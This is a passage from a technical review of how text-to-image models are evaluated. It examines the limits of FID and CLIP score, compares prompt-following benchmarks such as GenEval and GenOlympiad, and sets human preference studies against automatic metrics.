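Kirstain and colleagues found that people tended to prefer the models with worse COCO FID. The team generated a picture for each of 100 random COCO captions with each of nine models. Human experts, who were friends and colleagues of the team, ranked the nine pictures for each caption, and the team used these rankings to calculate a win rate for each model. They then calculated a second win rate by letting the model with the lower FID win every comparison. The correlation between the two win rates was −0.900. For PickScore, a network the team had trained on choices from the web app, the correlation with the experts' win rates was 0.917.

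However, the nine "models" are three networks, each run at guidance scales of 3, 6 and 9. One network, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, is a fine-tuned version of another, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The team suspects that guidance caused the negative correlation, because a higher scale produces more vivid pictures, which people like but which look less like COCO's photographs.

If so, the correlation says little about whether FID can rank different networks. Suppose FID puts the three networks in the right order at every guidance scale, but always prefers a lower scale where people prefer a higher one. FID's ranking would then be:

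| FID rank | Version | Human rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | networks A, B, C at scale 3 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 4, 5, 6 | networks A, B, C at scale 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 7, 8, 9 | networks A, B, C at scale 9 | 1, 2, 3 |

The correlation between these ranks is −0.8, even though FID never ranks a worse network above a better one at the same scale. The observed −0.9 is therefore good evidence that COCO FID penalises the guidance people like. It is weak evidence that better models have worse FIDs, although Podell and colleagues cite it to support their own result.

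### Judging realism instead of appeal

People may prefer vivid pictures to realistic ones, in which case FID could still be a fair measure of realism. Otani and colleagues provide a check on this. In their study, three people rated each picture from 1 to 5 on whether it looked AI-generated or real. They rated pictures that four models generated from 1,000 COCO captions, along with the real photographs.

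| Source of the pictures | Realism | FID |
|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 34.46 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 29.57 |
| GLIDE (small public version) | 2.56 | 39.80 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.09 | 32.19 |
| Real photographs | 4.49 | |

FID ranks three of the six pairs of models in the same order as the raters did, the number expected by chance. It ranks CogView2 first and GLIDE last, although CogView2's pictures contained more visible artifacts than Stable Diffusion's. Both diffusion models were more realistic than both of the others, but a chart of these FIDs would not show that difference. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation, and the FIDs of LAFITE and CogView2 are 5 to 8 points above their published values, so the procedure must have differed from the usual one. But the test used COCO captions and asked about realism, which should have favoured FID.

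A reference set closer to what users ask for doesn't necessarily help. In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected 25,205 choices from a chat channel where users generated a few pictures with Stable Diffusion and selected one. For 10,000 of the prompts, the team found the closest image in LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, and used these as the reference set. The pictures that users had chosen and those they had rejected had about the same FID. But this was a hard test for FID, because both sets came from the same model and prompts and would have had similar statistics even if users chose carefully.

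### Six reference sets and one generator

Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, changed the reference set while keeping the generator the same. For each picture in six datasets, they generated one picture from its caption or class name, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a guidance scale of 7.5. They repeated this with 15 to 50 denoising steps, in increments of 5. More steps generally improved the pictures, so FID should have fallen on all six datasets.

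It fell on only two of them, both collections of faces. The last two columns give R², the share of the variation in FID across the eight step counts that a straight-line fit on precision or recall accounts for.

| Reference set | Contents | FID with better pictures | R² with precision | R² with recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | portraits | improves | 0.989 | 0.672 |
| CelebA-HQ | celebrity portraits | improves | 0.951 | 0.001 |
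| MJHQ-30K | pictures from Midjourney, a commercial generator | in between | 0.734 | 0.025 |
| ImageNet | photographs in 1,000 classes | worsens | 0.690 | 0.949 |
| Flickr30K | captioned photographs | worsens | 0.314 | 0.850 |
| COCO | captioned photographs | worsens | 0.676 | 0.833 |

FID followed precision, the measure of realism, on the face datasets, but on COCO it followed recall, the measure of variety, more closely. Lee and Pak conclude that FID depends mainly on coverage when the reference set is diverse, so it can get worse when the pictures improve but lose some variety. COCO supports this less clearly than Flickr30K does, since 0.833 and 0.676 are not far apart for only eight data points.

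The scores still depended on the reference set when DINOv2 replaced Inception-v3 and when KID replaced the Fréchet distance. The choice of photographs is therefore a separate problem that a better network or formula would not solve.

ImageReward, the quality measure, is itself a network trained on about 137,000 judgments by paid raters. In a separate test by Kirstain and colleagues, it predicted which picture a user preferred with 61.1 per cent accuracy, against 56.8 for random guessing and 68.0 for human experts. Its errors on single pictures partly average out over 30,000 pictures, but a general bias, such as scoring tidy compositions too highly, would not. More denoising steps usually improve a picture, so the pictures probably did get better between 15 and 50 steps, but the size of the improvement is less certain.

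#### Does the spread of the photographs explain it?

Lee and Pak attribute the differences to how concentrated each reference set is in feature space, which they measure by density and effective rank. Density is the average of −log d, where d is the distance from a picture to its 80th-nearest neighbour, so it is higher when pictures lie close together. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions over which the features spread. To calculate it, they divide the singular values of the feature table (the amounts of spread along its main directions) by their sum, then take the exponential of the entropy of these shares. If 100 directions had equal spread and the rest had none, the effective rank would be 100.

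| Reference set | Density | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | −2.36 | 1,220 |
| FFHQ | −2.48 | 1,243 |
| COCO | −2.67 | 1,337 |
| ImageNet | −2.68 | 1,431 |
| MJHQ-30K | −2.74 | 1,341 |
| Flickr30K | −2.80 | 1,341 |

Density accounts for 71 per cent of the variation in how FID responded to extra steps, and effective rank for 66 per cent. But with only six datasets, these figures may reflect little more than a difference between faces and everything else. MJHQ-30K and Flickr30K have the same effective rank, yet FID clearly worsened only on Flickr30K. MJHQ-30K is less dense than COCO, where FID also worsened.

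The paper's mathematical model doesn't explain the reversal either. It assumes that real features vary in r of D directions and that generated features are the real ones plus random noise of variance λ². For small amounts of noise, this gives

FID ≈ (D − r)λ²

In this model, better pictures have less noise, so FID always falls as quality improves, but more slowly when r is large. With D = 2,048 and the effective ranks above in place of r, D − r is 805 for FFHQ and 711 for COCO. For the same improvement, FID would therefore fall about 12 per cent less on COCO than on FFHQ. Lee and Pak acknowledge that a richer model is needed to produce the change of direction.

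They also note that Stable Diffusion 1.5 may generate some of these subjects better than others, which could affect the results independently of the datasets' geometry. The reversal on COCO is well supported for this generator, since Lee and Kim found it too, but nobody has shown that it holds for other generators.

Some researchers advise using concentrated reference sets such as FFHQ, which contains only portraits of faces. This avoids one problem, but Inception features are a poor guide to the quality of faces. A set of portraits also can't show whether a text-to-image model can draw anything else.

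### Zero-shot scores since GLIDE

Several models from 2025 and 2026 have zero-shot scores close to GLIDE's from 2021. Most of the newer scores in this table come from *CoRe* (2026), which introduces a small model of the same name and compares it with others.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training pairs | Zero-shot COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | 2021 | 3.5 billion | 250 million | 12.24 |
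| FLUID-L | 2025 | 5.4 billion | 12 million | 9.62 |
| DREAM-L | 2026 | 5.5 billion | 12 million | 10.0 |
| CoRe | 2026 | 0.4 billion | 12 million | 10.10 |
| MiniT2I-B/32 | 2026 | 0.6 billion | 12 million | 13.42 |
| UNIFIED-L | 2026 | 0.6 billion | 36 million | 18.74 |

The best of the newer scores is about a fifth lower than GLIDE's, whereas GLIDE had more than halved DALL·E's score within a year. The newer models are research models trained on little data, so their scores don't show how low the largest models could go. The table also leaves out gains in efficiency, which FID doesn't measure. CoRe has a better score than GLIDE with about a ninth of the parameters and a twentieth of the data.

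*Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) reports a lower score, 6.20, for its own model and 7.18 for a more conventional network trained on the same data. Both scores are for pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, which contain little of the fine detail that had worsened DALL·E's score, so neither belongs on a chart with the others.

A flat series of scores could mean that the models stopped improving or that the score stopped reflecting their improvement. Versions of CoRe show how the score can work and how it can fail. GenEval, in the second column, automatically tests whether a picture matches the objects, numbers, colours and positions in the prompt, and higher is better. CC12M is the set of web images the model trained on.

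| Version of CoRe | GenEval | FID on COCO | FID on CC12M |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training to match pictures with text | 0.193 | 23.20 | 9.73 |
| Matching first, then generation | 0.400 | 12.44 | 7.99 |
| Both together | 0.448 | 10.20 | 4.37 |
| Fine-tuned on about 120,000 further examples | 0.806 | 31.81 | 15.27 |
| Fine-tuned, shortened to 9 network passes | 0.797 | 36.05 | 18.93 |
| Fine-tuned, shortened to 2 network passes | 0.782 | 27.12 | 17.27 |

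The models in the first three rows were trained on the same images, and FID and GenEval rank them in the same order. Fine-tuning then nearly doubled the GenEval score but tripled the COCO FID. By FID, the fine-tuned 2026 model is worse than DALL·E, which scored about 28 in 2021. Among the shortened versions, the one with fewer passes has the better FID on both reference sets but the lower GenEval score.

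The fine-tuned model made pictures of 512 × 512 pixels instead of 256 × 256, which may account for some of the increase. GenEval also doesn't measure realism, so the pictures could have followed the prompt better and looked less natural. But FID rose on CC12M too, which suggests that fine-tuning moved the pictures away from ordinary web images in general, not only from COCO. MiniT2I shows a similar pattern. In *CoRe*'s measurements, a version with extra training had a much higher GenEval score than the one in the table above (0.873 against 0.505) but a worse COCO FID (15.54 against 13.42). The two versions also differ in design, so the extra training may not be the only reason.

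Saturation is the better explanation for the flat scores. The GenEval results and the SDXL vote both show models improving while COCO FID got worse. Image generators also still had plenty of room to improve in 2023, when raters gave Stable Diffusion's pictures 3.09 for realism and real photographs 4.49.

### What real photographs would score

Even two sets of real photographs have an FID above zero because of finite-sample bias. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) computes the FID between the training and validation parts of several real datasets and treats it as the lowest score a generator can achieve.

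An FID floor of around 2 seems reasonable as a rough estimate for COCO. Chen's two sets of real CIFAR-10 photographs had an FID of 1.99 with 25,000 pictures, which would fall to about 1.7 with 30,000, but COCO's photographs are larger and may vary more.

A floor makes late progress look smaller than it is. Suppose the floor is 2 and each new model halves the remaining distance to it:

| Model | Distance above the floor | FID | Fall in FID |
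|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 42% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 36% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 28% |

Each step halves the remaining distance, but the fall in FID shrinks from 42 to 28 per cent and would keep shrinking. Without the floor, FID would halve each time.

Models that work on compressed pictures are also at a disadvantage. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compact code, and a separate network turns the code back into pixels. Podell and colleagues compressed and restored real COCO photographs and measured an FID between 4.4 and 5.0 for three such networks, with SDXL's the lowest. So a model could get every object and its position right and still have an FID several points higher because fine detail was lost. The increase is probably smaller with the usual 30,000 pictures, since this test used COCO's 2017 validation set, which has only 5,000.

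These floors explain only part of the flattening on COCO, since scores around 10 are still well above 2. The rest probably comes from the difference in content. If a model makes tidier or more polished pictures than those in COCO, the mismatch sets a second, higher floor on its score, however good its pictures become. Developers raise this floor when they train a model to produce what users like.

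### Saturation on ImageNet

ImageNet FID has saturated too, in a different way. By 2026, many generators, including some not trained directly on FID, scored about 1.5 or lower, below the 1.68 that Yang and colleagues measured for real validation photographs. This is possible because a generator learns from the same training photographs that serve as the reference set, and its developers often choose its settings by FID, so its statistics can be closer to the reference than those of new photographs.

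Yang and colleagues plotted the same generators over time by FID and by their average over six networks. The problem looks solved on the FID chart, but the six-network average shows that even the strongest existing models are still far from the real photographs.

A zero-shot model has less chance of scoring a better FID than real photographs on COCO, because it doesn't train on COCO's training set. Its FID can stay flat or rise because its images are becoming less like the reference photographs to suit users who want something else.

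## Whether the picture matches the prompt

FID ignores the prompts, and *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how this can go wrong. A test set has one captioned photograph of a dog and one of a cat. A model draws a perfect cat for the dog caption and a perfect dog for the cat caption. Neither image matches its caption, but FID is close to zero because the real and generated sets each contain one dog and one cat.

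Given 30,000 captions, a program that ignored them all and returned unused COCO photographs at random would get about the best FID that finite-sample bias allows.

Following prompts can still improve a model's FID indirectly. If a model can't draw giraffes, its pictures will contain too few of them, which shifts the pictures' average features. That may be why FID and GenEval agreed on the three versions of CoRe trained on the same images. But once a model draws giraffes about as often as they occur in the reference photographs, drawing them for the right captions doesn't improve its FID any further.

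FID therefore misses a large part of what was new in 2021 and 2022. A GAN trained on COCO only had to handle captions much like those in its training data. From DALL·E onwards, people could describe scenes that nobody had photographed and often get a recognisable picture. Measuring that gain requires a metric that takes the prompt into account.

### A Fréchet distance for each prompt

Koo and colleagues propose cFreD, a version of the Fréchet distance that compares real and generated pictures prompt by prompt. They adapted it from an earlier measure for models that turn one image into another. Write x for the prompt, m and C for the mean and covariance of the real pictures' features given that prompt, and m′ and C′ for those of the generated ones:

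cFreD = E[‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2√(CC′))]

The expression in brackets is the FID formula, and E is the average over all prompts. A test set usually has only one real picture per prompt, which is too few to calculate a mean. The method therefore converts each prompt into numbers with a text network and estimates each prompt's mean as a linear function of those numbers.

In the dog and cat example, suppose the caption's text number and the picture's single feature are both −1 for a dog and 1 for a cat. For a caption with text number x, the real picture has feature x and the swapped picture has feature −x. These features differ by 2 for both captions, so cFreD is 2² = 4. Over the whole set, though, the real and swapped pictures both have mean 0 and variance 1, so FID is 0.

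cFreD also replaces Inception-v3 with DINOv2. It still relies on means and covariances, so it can miss the same differences in the shape of the two clouds as FID. It also requires a reference picture for every prompt, which rules out prompts for scenes that don't exist unless someone supplies a picture of them.

### How CLIP score works

Most researchers instead report FID together with the CLIP score. CLIP has an image network and a text network, each of which outputs a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists similar for a picture and its own caption, and dissimilar for a picture and another picture's caption.

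Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this similarity into a score. Their version of CLIP takes a picture of 224 × 224 pixels and produces 512 numbers. The text network produces another 512 from the caption, to which they add the words "A photo depicts" at the start. They then compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With c for the caption's list and v for the picture's,

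CLIP score = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

In practice the cosine ranged from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches this to a range of 0 to 1. A picture with a cosine of 0.30 scores 0.75. A model's score is the average over all its pictures. Text-to-image papers often leave out the factor and multiply the cosine by 100, so their scores are typically around 30.

Hessel and colleagues designed CLIP score to judge computer-written captions for photographs. In one of their tests, each of 32,000 photographs came with a correct caption and a copy with one wrong noun phrase, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The correct caption got the higher score 87 per cent of the time, so CLIP score is fairly good at detecting a wrong object. However, image generators often draw the right objects in the wrong number, place or colour.

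### Word order, counting and colours

"A brown dog and a black cat" and "a black dog and a brown cat" contain the same words, and only their order determines which animal is brown. To test how well CLIP score handles such prompts, *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) collected 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 pictures. Two thirds of the pictures came from two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd's IF-XL, and the rest were web images that CLIP had picked as matches for the prompts.

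Ghosh and colleagues used CLIP score to label each picture correct or incorrect, choosing the cut-off for each type of prompt that agreed best with the human answers. These labels matched people's answers on 80 per cent of the pictures, while two people agreed with each other on 88 per cent. CLIP score did well when the prompt named a single object. On counting, it agreed with people less often than the researchers' own test, which uses an object detector, by 22 percentage points. It was also clearly worse on relative position, where "a dog to the left of a cat" and "a cat to the left of a dog" again differ only in word order.

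The evidence is less clear for attribute binding, which means giving each object its own colour. CLIP score agreed with people almost as well as the detector-based test did, scoring 0.47 against 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two people was 0.65. The tuned cut-offs also make CLIP score look better than it would in practice, where researchers have no human answers to tune it on.

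### Models that already use CLIP

A model can also score well because its developers used CLIP to build it. Galatolo, Cimino and Cogotti (2022) point out in *TeTIm-Eval* that DALL·E 2 uses CLIP while generating a picture, and that Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on data filtered with CLIP. This could give both models an unfair advantage on CLIP score, like the one Projected GANs have on FID.

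CLIP score nevertheless agreed roughly with people in their comparison of five models, one of the few from 2022 to use the same prompts for every model. They wrote captions for 300 paintings, drawings and photographs. They showed people a caption with the original picture and a generated one, and asked which was the original. 183 people gave 5,010 answers. A value of 50 per cent in the last column would mean that people were guessing.

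| Model | CLIP score | Originals correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | 22 | 73% |
| Latent Diffusion | 26 | 71% |
| Craiyon | 28 | 71% |
| DALL·E 2 | 29 | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion | 29 | 62% |

DALL·E 2 appeared about four months after GLIDE, so a chart of this column would show a jump of seven points in early 2022. But the version of GLIDE that OpenAI released is much smaller than the one in its paper, and DALL·E 2 benefited from using CLIP. Both differences make the jump look larger than OpenAI's real progress in those months. Craiyon, a small transformer modelled on the first DALL·E, came within a point of the two best models on CLIP score, but people spotted its pictures noticeably more often.

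### A low ceiling

CLIP score also stops separating models once they are fairly good. Ghosh and colleagues measured 36.7 for SDXL and 36.5 for IF-XL, although IF-XL did clearly better in their detector-based test. Koo and colleagues scored nine models on COCO captions, from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, to models from 2024 and 2025. All nine scored between 30.7 and 31.7, and FLUX.1, the model people liked best, scored lowest. A chart of these scores would show no progress from 2022 to 2025.

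Generated pictures may even have higher CLIP scores than real photographs with their captions. This is plausible because a photograph contains many things that its caption leaves out, while a generated picture can contain little beyond what the caption mentions. Koo and colleagues' results on another collection seem to confirm it. Real COCO photographs had the lowest CLIP score of ten sources, although people ranked them second. LAFITE, a GAN trained using CLIP, had the highest score, but people ranked it last.

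But that table may contain an error. It lists GLIDE as people's favourite and Stable Diffusion 2.0 as second to last, while participants in Galatolo and colleagues' study found GLIDE the least convincing and an earlier version of Stable Diffusion the most convincing. The table's CLIP scores are also about half those in the paper's other tables. If the rows are mislabelled, the result for real photographs could be wrong too.

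### Four models in the PartiPrompts arena

FID did better than CLIP score in one comparison with human preferences. In the PartiPrompts arena, a website that no longer collects votes, people saw pictures for 1,600 prompts and chose between models. Koo and colleagues compared the resulting win rates with several automatic measures:

| Model | Win rate | FID | CLIP score | cFreD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
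| SDXL | 69.8% | 31.24 | 32.79 | 2.98 |
| Kandinsky 2 | 46.1% | 32.08 | 32.62 | 3.21 |
| Würstchen | 42.7% | 38.43 | 31.72 | 4.18 |
| Karlo | 29.2% | 48.40 | 33.01 | 5.45 |
| Squared correlation with win rate | | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

FID ranked all four models in the same order as people did, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. CLIP score ranked the least popular model first. The published scores give CLIP a value of almost zero, lower than the 0.12 that the paper reports. FID therefore predicted people's choices better than CLIP score did, even though FID ignores the prompt and CLIP score is designed to check it. Anyone who dismisses FID for text-to-image models has to explain this result. Four models are too few for cFreD's lead of 0.03 over FID to be meaningful.

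The choice of reference pictures probably explains this. The arena has no photographs to match its prompts, so for each prompt Koo and colleagues used the generated picture that people had preferred. SDXL, the most popular model, must have supplied a large share of these references, so its FID was computed partly against its own pictures. This pushes FID's ranking towards the human one whether or not its features capture anything people care about. cFreD benefits in the same way. The team also chose cFreD's image and text networks after trying every pairing of 43 image networks with 43 text networks, and used the arena's rankings to study how these choices affected the result.

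The test on COCO captions is more demanding because its references are the original photographs and its human ratings come from a separate public leaderboard. Nine models make 36 pairs, of which guessing would order 18 correctly on average.

| Measure | Squared correlation with human ratings | Pairs in the human order |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.08 | 15 of 36 |
| CLIP score | 0.00 | 17 of 36 |
| cFreD | 0.33 | 24 of 36 |
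| ImageReward | 0.69 | 29 of 36 |

A squared correlation doesn't show direction, but the published scores show a slight tendency for the models people preferred to have worse FIDs. This test used only 1,000 captions, which is too few for a stable FID. The leaderboard's voters also saw different prompts and could vote for a picture because it was beautiful. Neither comparison isolates how well a model follows its prompt.

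### Scoring one prompt piece by piece

Composition tests isolate how well a picture matches its prompt. They use prompts that name particular objects, numbers, colours or positions, and check whether the picture contains them. An early example is DrawBench, a list of about 200 prompts that Google published with Imagen in 2022. People judge the pictures, so each new comparison requires another round of judging. T2I-CompBench, from 2023, replaces the human judges with object detectors and networks that match images with text.

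GenEval, also from 2023, has 553 prompts in six groups: one object, two objects, a specified number of objects (two to four), one coloured object, two objects in given positions, and two objects in different colours. Ghosh and colleagues filled in templates at random, so some prompts are unusual, such as one for a blue cow.

Take the prompt "a photo of a green cup and a yellow bowl". The model makes four pictures, and the test scores each of them as follows:

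1. An object detector searches the picture for cups and bowls. If either is missing, the picture fails.
2. The program cuts out the cup along its outline and replaces the background with grey.
3. CLIP compares the cut-out with "a photo of a red cup", "a photo of a green cup" and so on for every colour on the list, and the best match counts as the cup's colour.
4. The program does the same with the bowl.
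5. The picture passes if the cup is green and the bowl is yellow. A yellow cup beside a green bowl fails.

For counting prompts, GenEval counts the detected objects, and for position prompts it compares the centres of the boxes that the detector draws around the objects. If two of a prompt's four pictures pass, the prompt scores 50 per cent. GenEval averages the scores within each group of prompts and then averages the six groups. Its results matched human judgment on 83 per cent of the 1,200 pictures, and on 91 per cent of those where the human judges all agreed.

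A detector recognises only the kinds of object it was trained on. GenEval's was trained on the 80 kinds in COCO, so it can count people but not their fingers. Newer tests therefore use a network that can answer questions about pictures. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of doing this. Suppose the prompt is "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep", and the picture is correct except that it shows four pigs.

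- TIFA uses a language model to write questions about the prompt, such as "What colour are the pigs?", and the score is the share that the second network answers as expected. With one question for each of the five elements (pigs, pink, three, jumping over, sheep), four answers are right and the picture scores 0.80.
- VQAScore asks a single question, whether the picture shows the whole prompt. The score is the probability that the network gives to "yes".
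- Soft-TIFA, Kamath and colleagues' own method, also has a question for each element but uses the probability of the right answer. If these probabilities are 0.95, 0.90, 0.05, 0.90 and 0.95, their ordinary average is 0.75. The geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is 0.52, because it penalises a single failure more heavily.

The team compared the methods by measuring how often each one scored a picture that people considered correct above one they considered wrong. The figure was 94.5 per cent for Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean, 92.4 for VQAScore and 91.6 for TIFA. The differences are small, and all three methods are much better than chance. But the geometric mean can be well above the share of prompts that a model gets right. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a Google model, it was 44.6, while people found only 31.0 per cent of the pictures fully correct.

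### A jump in 2022 or a longer climb

Ghosh and colleagues ran models from 2021 to 2023 through the same test. The oldest, minDALL-E, is a small open model inspired by DALL·E, and the others are diffusion models.

| Model | Year | One object | Two objects | Counting | One colour | Position | Two colours | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minDALL-E | 2021 | 73% | 11% | 12% | 37% | 2% | 1% | 23% |
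| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 97% | 38% | 35% | 76% | 4% | 6% | 43% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 98% | 51% | 44% | 85% | 7% | 17% | 50% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 98% | 74% | 39% | 85% | 15% | 23% | 55% |
| IF-XL | 2023 | 97% | 74% | 66% | 81% | 13% | 35% | 61% |

The overall score rose by 20 points from minDALL-E to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by another 18 points to IF-XL, which came out about half a year later. These gains give no sign that 2022 was exceptional. For one object, however, nearly all the progress came by 2022, and the score then stayed flat because it had almost reached 100 per cent. For two colours, nearly all of it came after Stable Diffusion 1.5. Charts of these two tasks would therefore show rapid progress at different times, even though they describe the same models.

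minDALL-E is a weak starting point. The best models of 2021 were much larger and might have scored higher, which would make the rise to 2022 smaller. Ghosh and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, so the table doesn't include DALL·E 2 or Imagen. It also has no GANs, so it can't show whether images matched their prompts better after the field moved from GANs to diffusion.

Diffusion itself does not seem to have been the main source of later gains, since the four newest models all use it. Five successive versions of Stable Diffusion 1, each with more training, scored between 41 and 44 per cent. Version 2, which has a different and larger text network, scored 51 per cent. Ghosh and colleagues think the text network may explain the difference, though the developers of version 2 changed other things as well.

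Kamath and colleagues extended the series to 2025. Three human annotators judged whether each of the 553 pictures from each model matched its prompt, and the majority answer counted. The last column shows results on GenEval 2, a harder test by the same team.

| Model | Year | GenEval, automatic | GenEval, human | GenEval 2, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 44.8% | 42.5% | 2.5% |
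| SDXL | 2023 | 53.5% | 56.6% | 4.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 2024 | 69.8% | 75.2% | 14.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 62.9% | 73.1% | 15.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 2024 | 69.6% | 77.0% | 14.3% |
| Bagel | 2025 | 78.8% | 87.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 81.4% | 92.4% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2025 | 75.4% | 93.1% | 31.0% |

By human judgment, the share of correct pictures rose from 42.5 per cent in late 2022 to 93.1 per cent in 2025. That is about 19 points a year, roughly the same pace as the rise from minDALL-E to the Stable Diffusion models of 2022. Together the two tables suggest that 2022 was part of a longer, gradual improvement. They can't rule out a jump between the GANs and the first DALL·E, because nobody has run both through these tests.

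### How the tests age

GenEval's automatic score is 2 points above the human score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 but nearly 18 points below it for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Between these two models, the automatic score rises by 31 points and the human score by 51, so the automatic score misses about two fifths of the progress. It also ranks Gemini below Qwen-Image and Bagel, although people ranked Gemini first.

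Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. GenEval still uses the same detector and version of CLIP, but the pictures it scores have changed. For example, if a picture shows a suitcase under a table drawn realistically from the side, the boxes around the two objects overlap so much that the program can't recognise "under". The colour check makes mistakes with objects that have holes, because the background shows through. Such cases become more common as models produce more varied views and styles.

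Some of the gap already existed in the 2023 paper, where human annotators gave IF-XL 72 per cent and the automatic test gave it 61. Those annotators were also less strict than the ones Kamath and colleagues used. They gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 a score of 57 per cent, while the later group gave it 42.5, so the exact size of the drift depends on who judges. But Kamath and colleagues used the same procedure for all eight models, so different standards between studies can't explain why the gap grew within theirs.

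*EPIC* (2026), which introduces a method for making generators follow complex prompts, reports a similar problem with the newest models. It re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had marked as wrong, and GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them, or 84 per cent, did match the prompt. These judgments came from a language model rather than people, and the check covered only the failures, so it could not detect wrong pictures that GenEval had passed. Still, an error rate this high means that a low GenEval score now reflects errors in the test about as much as faults in the generator.

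Human ratings also show that GenEval has become too easy. Many developers now have a language model expand a short prompt into a detailed one before generating the image. With this help, the four strongest models scored between 94.8 and 96.7 per cent when people judged the images. One of the four, FLUX.1-dev, was released in August 2024. GenEval had therefore lost most of its power to separate the best models by then, although its automatic scores still seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement.

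Tests based on questions can also become outdated. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three question-answering networks released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each network's scores matched human judgments well for pictures from generators older than the network, but less well for pictures from newer ones. Soft-TIFA had less of this problem, perhaps because a question about one object is easier than a question about a whole scene. The team still expects that it could drift over a longer period.

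### The hardest prompts in 2026

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts with three to ten elements each, and a picture counts as correct only if every element is right. The best result people recorded was 35.8 per cent, for Qwen-Image with expanded prompts, although the same pictures contained 85.3 per cent of the individual elements. Models were good at drawing the right objects but had trouble with counting, positions and actions such as one animal chasing another. Hardly any pictures were fully correct for the prompts with the most elements.

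*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects 801 prompts that are especially hard for current models. One is for a picture of 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. The highest possible total is 138, so at least 16 of the dice must show a six, and the model has to work this out before drawing. Scoring begins with easy questions, such as whether the picture contains many dice and whether their top faces are visible. If any answer is no, the score is zero. Otherwise, a network draws a box around each die, a second check confirms that the boxes are in the right place, and the network records the number on each die. An ordinary program then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers. Under strict scoring, the picture passes only if there are 23 dice and they total 131.

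The best image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, passed 23.9 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI's models improved with each release, from 5.2 per cent for GPT-Image-1 to 6.0, 10.2 and then 14.9 per cent for GPT-Image-2.5. The first Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) scored 5.5 per cent. People had given the same model 93 per cent on GenEval and 31 per cent on GenEval 2, so scores for following prompts depend heavily on the test.

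The scores are low partly because Hu and colleagues looked for prompts that the models of 2026 would fail. They also leave out a picture when the boxes or lines can't be drawn reliably, for example because the objects overlap too much. Each model's score therefore covers a slightly different set of tasks, and a model may score higher if its failures are too messy to measure.

Much of the difficulty lies in reasoning rather than drawing. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 per cent without any change to the image model. On prompts that require a hidden calculation, like the one with the dice, it rose from 6.5 to 55.8 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote computer code to draw the pictures, scored 40.5 per cent overall, though its pictures were less attractive. A future rise on this test could come from a better language model rewriting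 prompts for an unchanged image generator, and FID on COCO photographs would probably change little.

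## What human judges preferred

Researchers can also show people two pictures made for the same prompt and ask which is better. The DALL·E, GLIDE, DALL·E 2 and Imagen papers all report comparisons of this kind between the new model and an earlier one. Judges strongly preferred DALL·E to DF-GAN, although DALL·E's FID was no better. DALL·E 2 had a better FID than GLIDE, but judges found its individual pictures no more realistic.

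| New model | Earlier model | Realism or quality | Match with the caption | FID, earlier to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E | DF-GAN | 90.0% | 93.3% | 26.5 to 27.5 |
| GLIDE | DALL·E | 87% | 69% | about 28 to 12.24 |
| DALL·E 2 | GLIDE | 48.9% | 45.3% | 12.24 to 10.39 |
| Imagen | DALL·E 2 | ahead in 11 of 11 categories | clearly ahead in 7 of 11 | 10.39 to 7.27 |

The percentages are the new model's win rates. The FIDs in the top row are approximate values from the DALL·E team's chart.

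### DALL·E against DF-GAN

Ramesh and colleagues took 1,000 COCO captions, made one pair of pictures for each, and posted the pairs on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Five workers judged which picture in each pair was more realistic and which matched the caption better. They had to pick a picture for realism, but could answer that neither matched the caption better. The majority vote decided each comparison. The team excluded one worker who often disagreed with the others and submitted many answers in under four seconds.

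DALL·E won 90.0 per cent of the pairs on realism and 93.3 per cent on matching the caption. Its FID was worse than DF-GAN's, slightly or clearly depending on who measured it. A chart of FID therefore shows no progress, or a decline, where people saw a large improvement. The blurring test suggests that FID penalised the missing fine detail, whereas the workers apparently cared more about whether the objects looked right.

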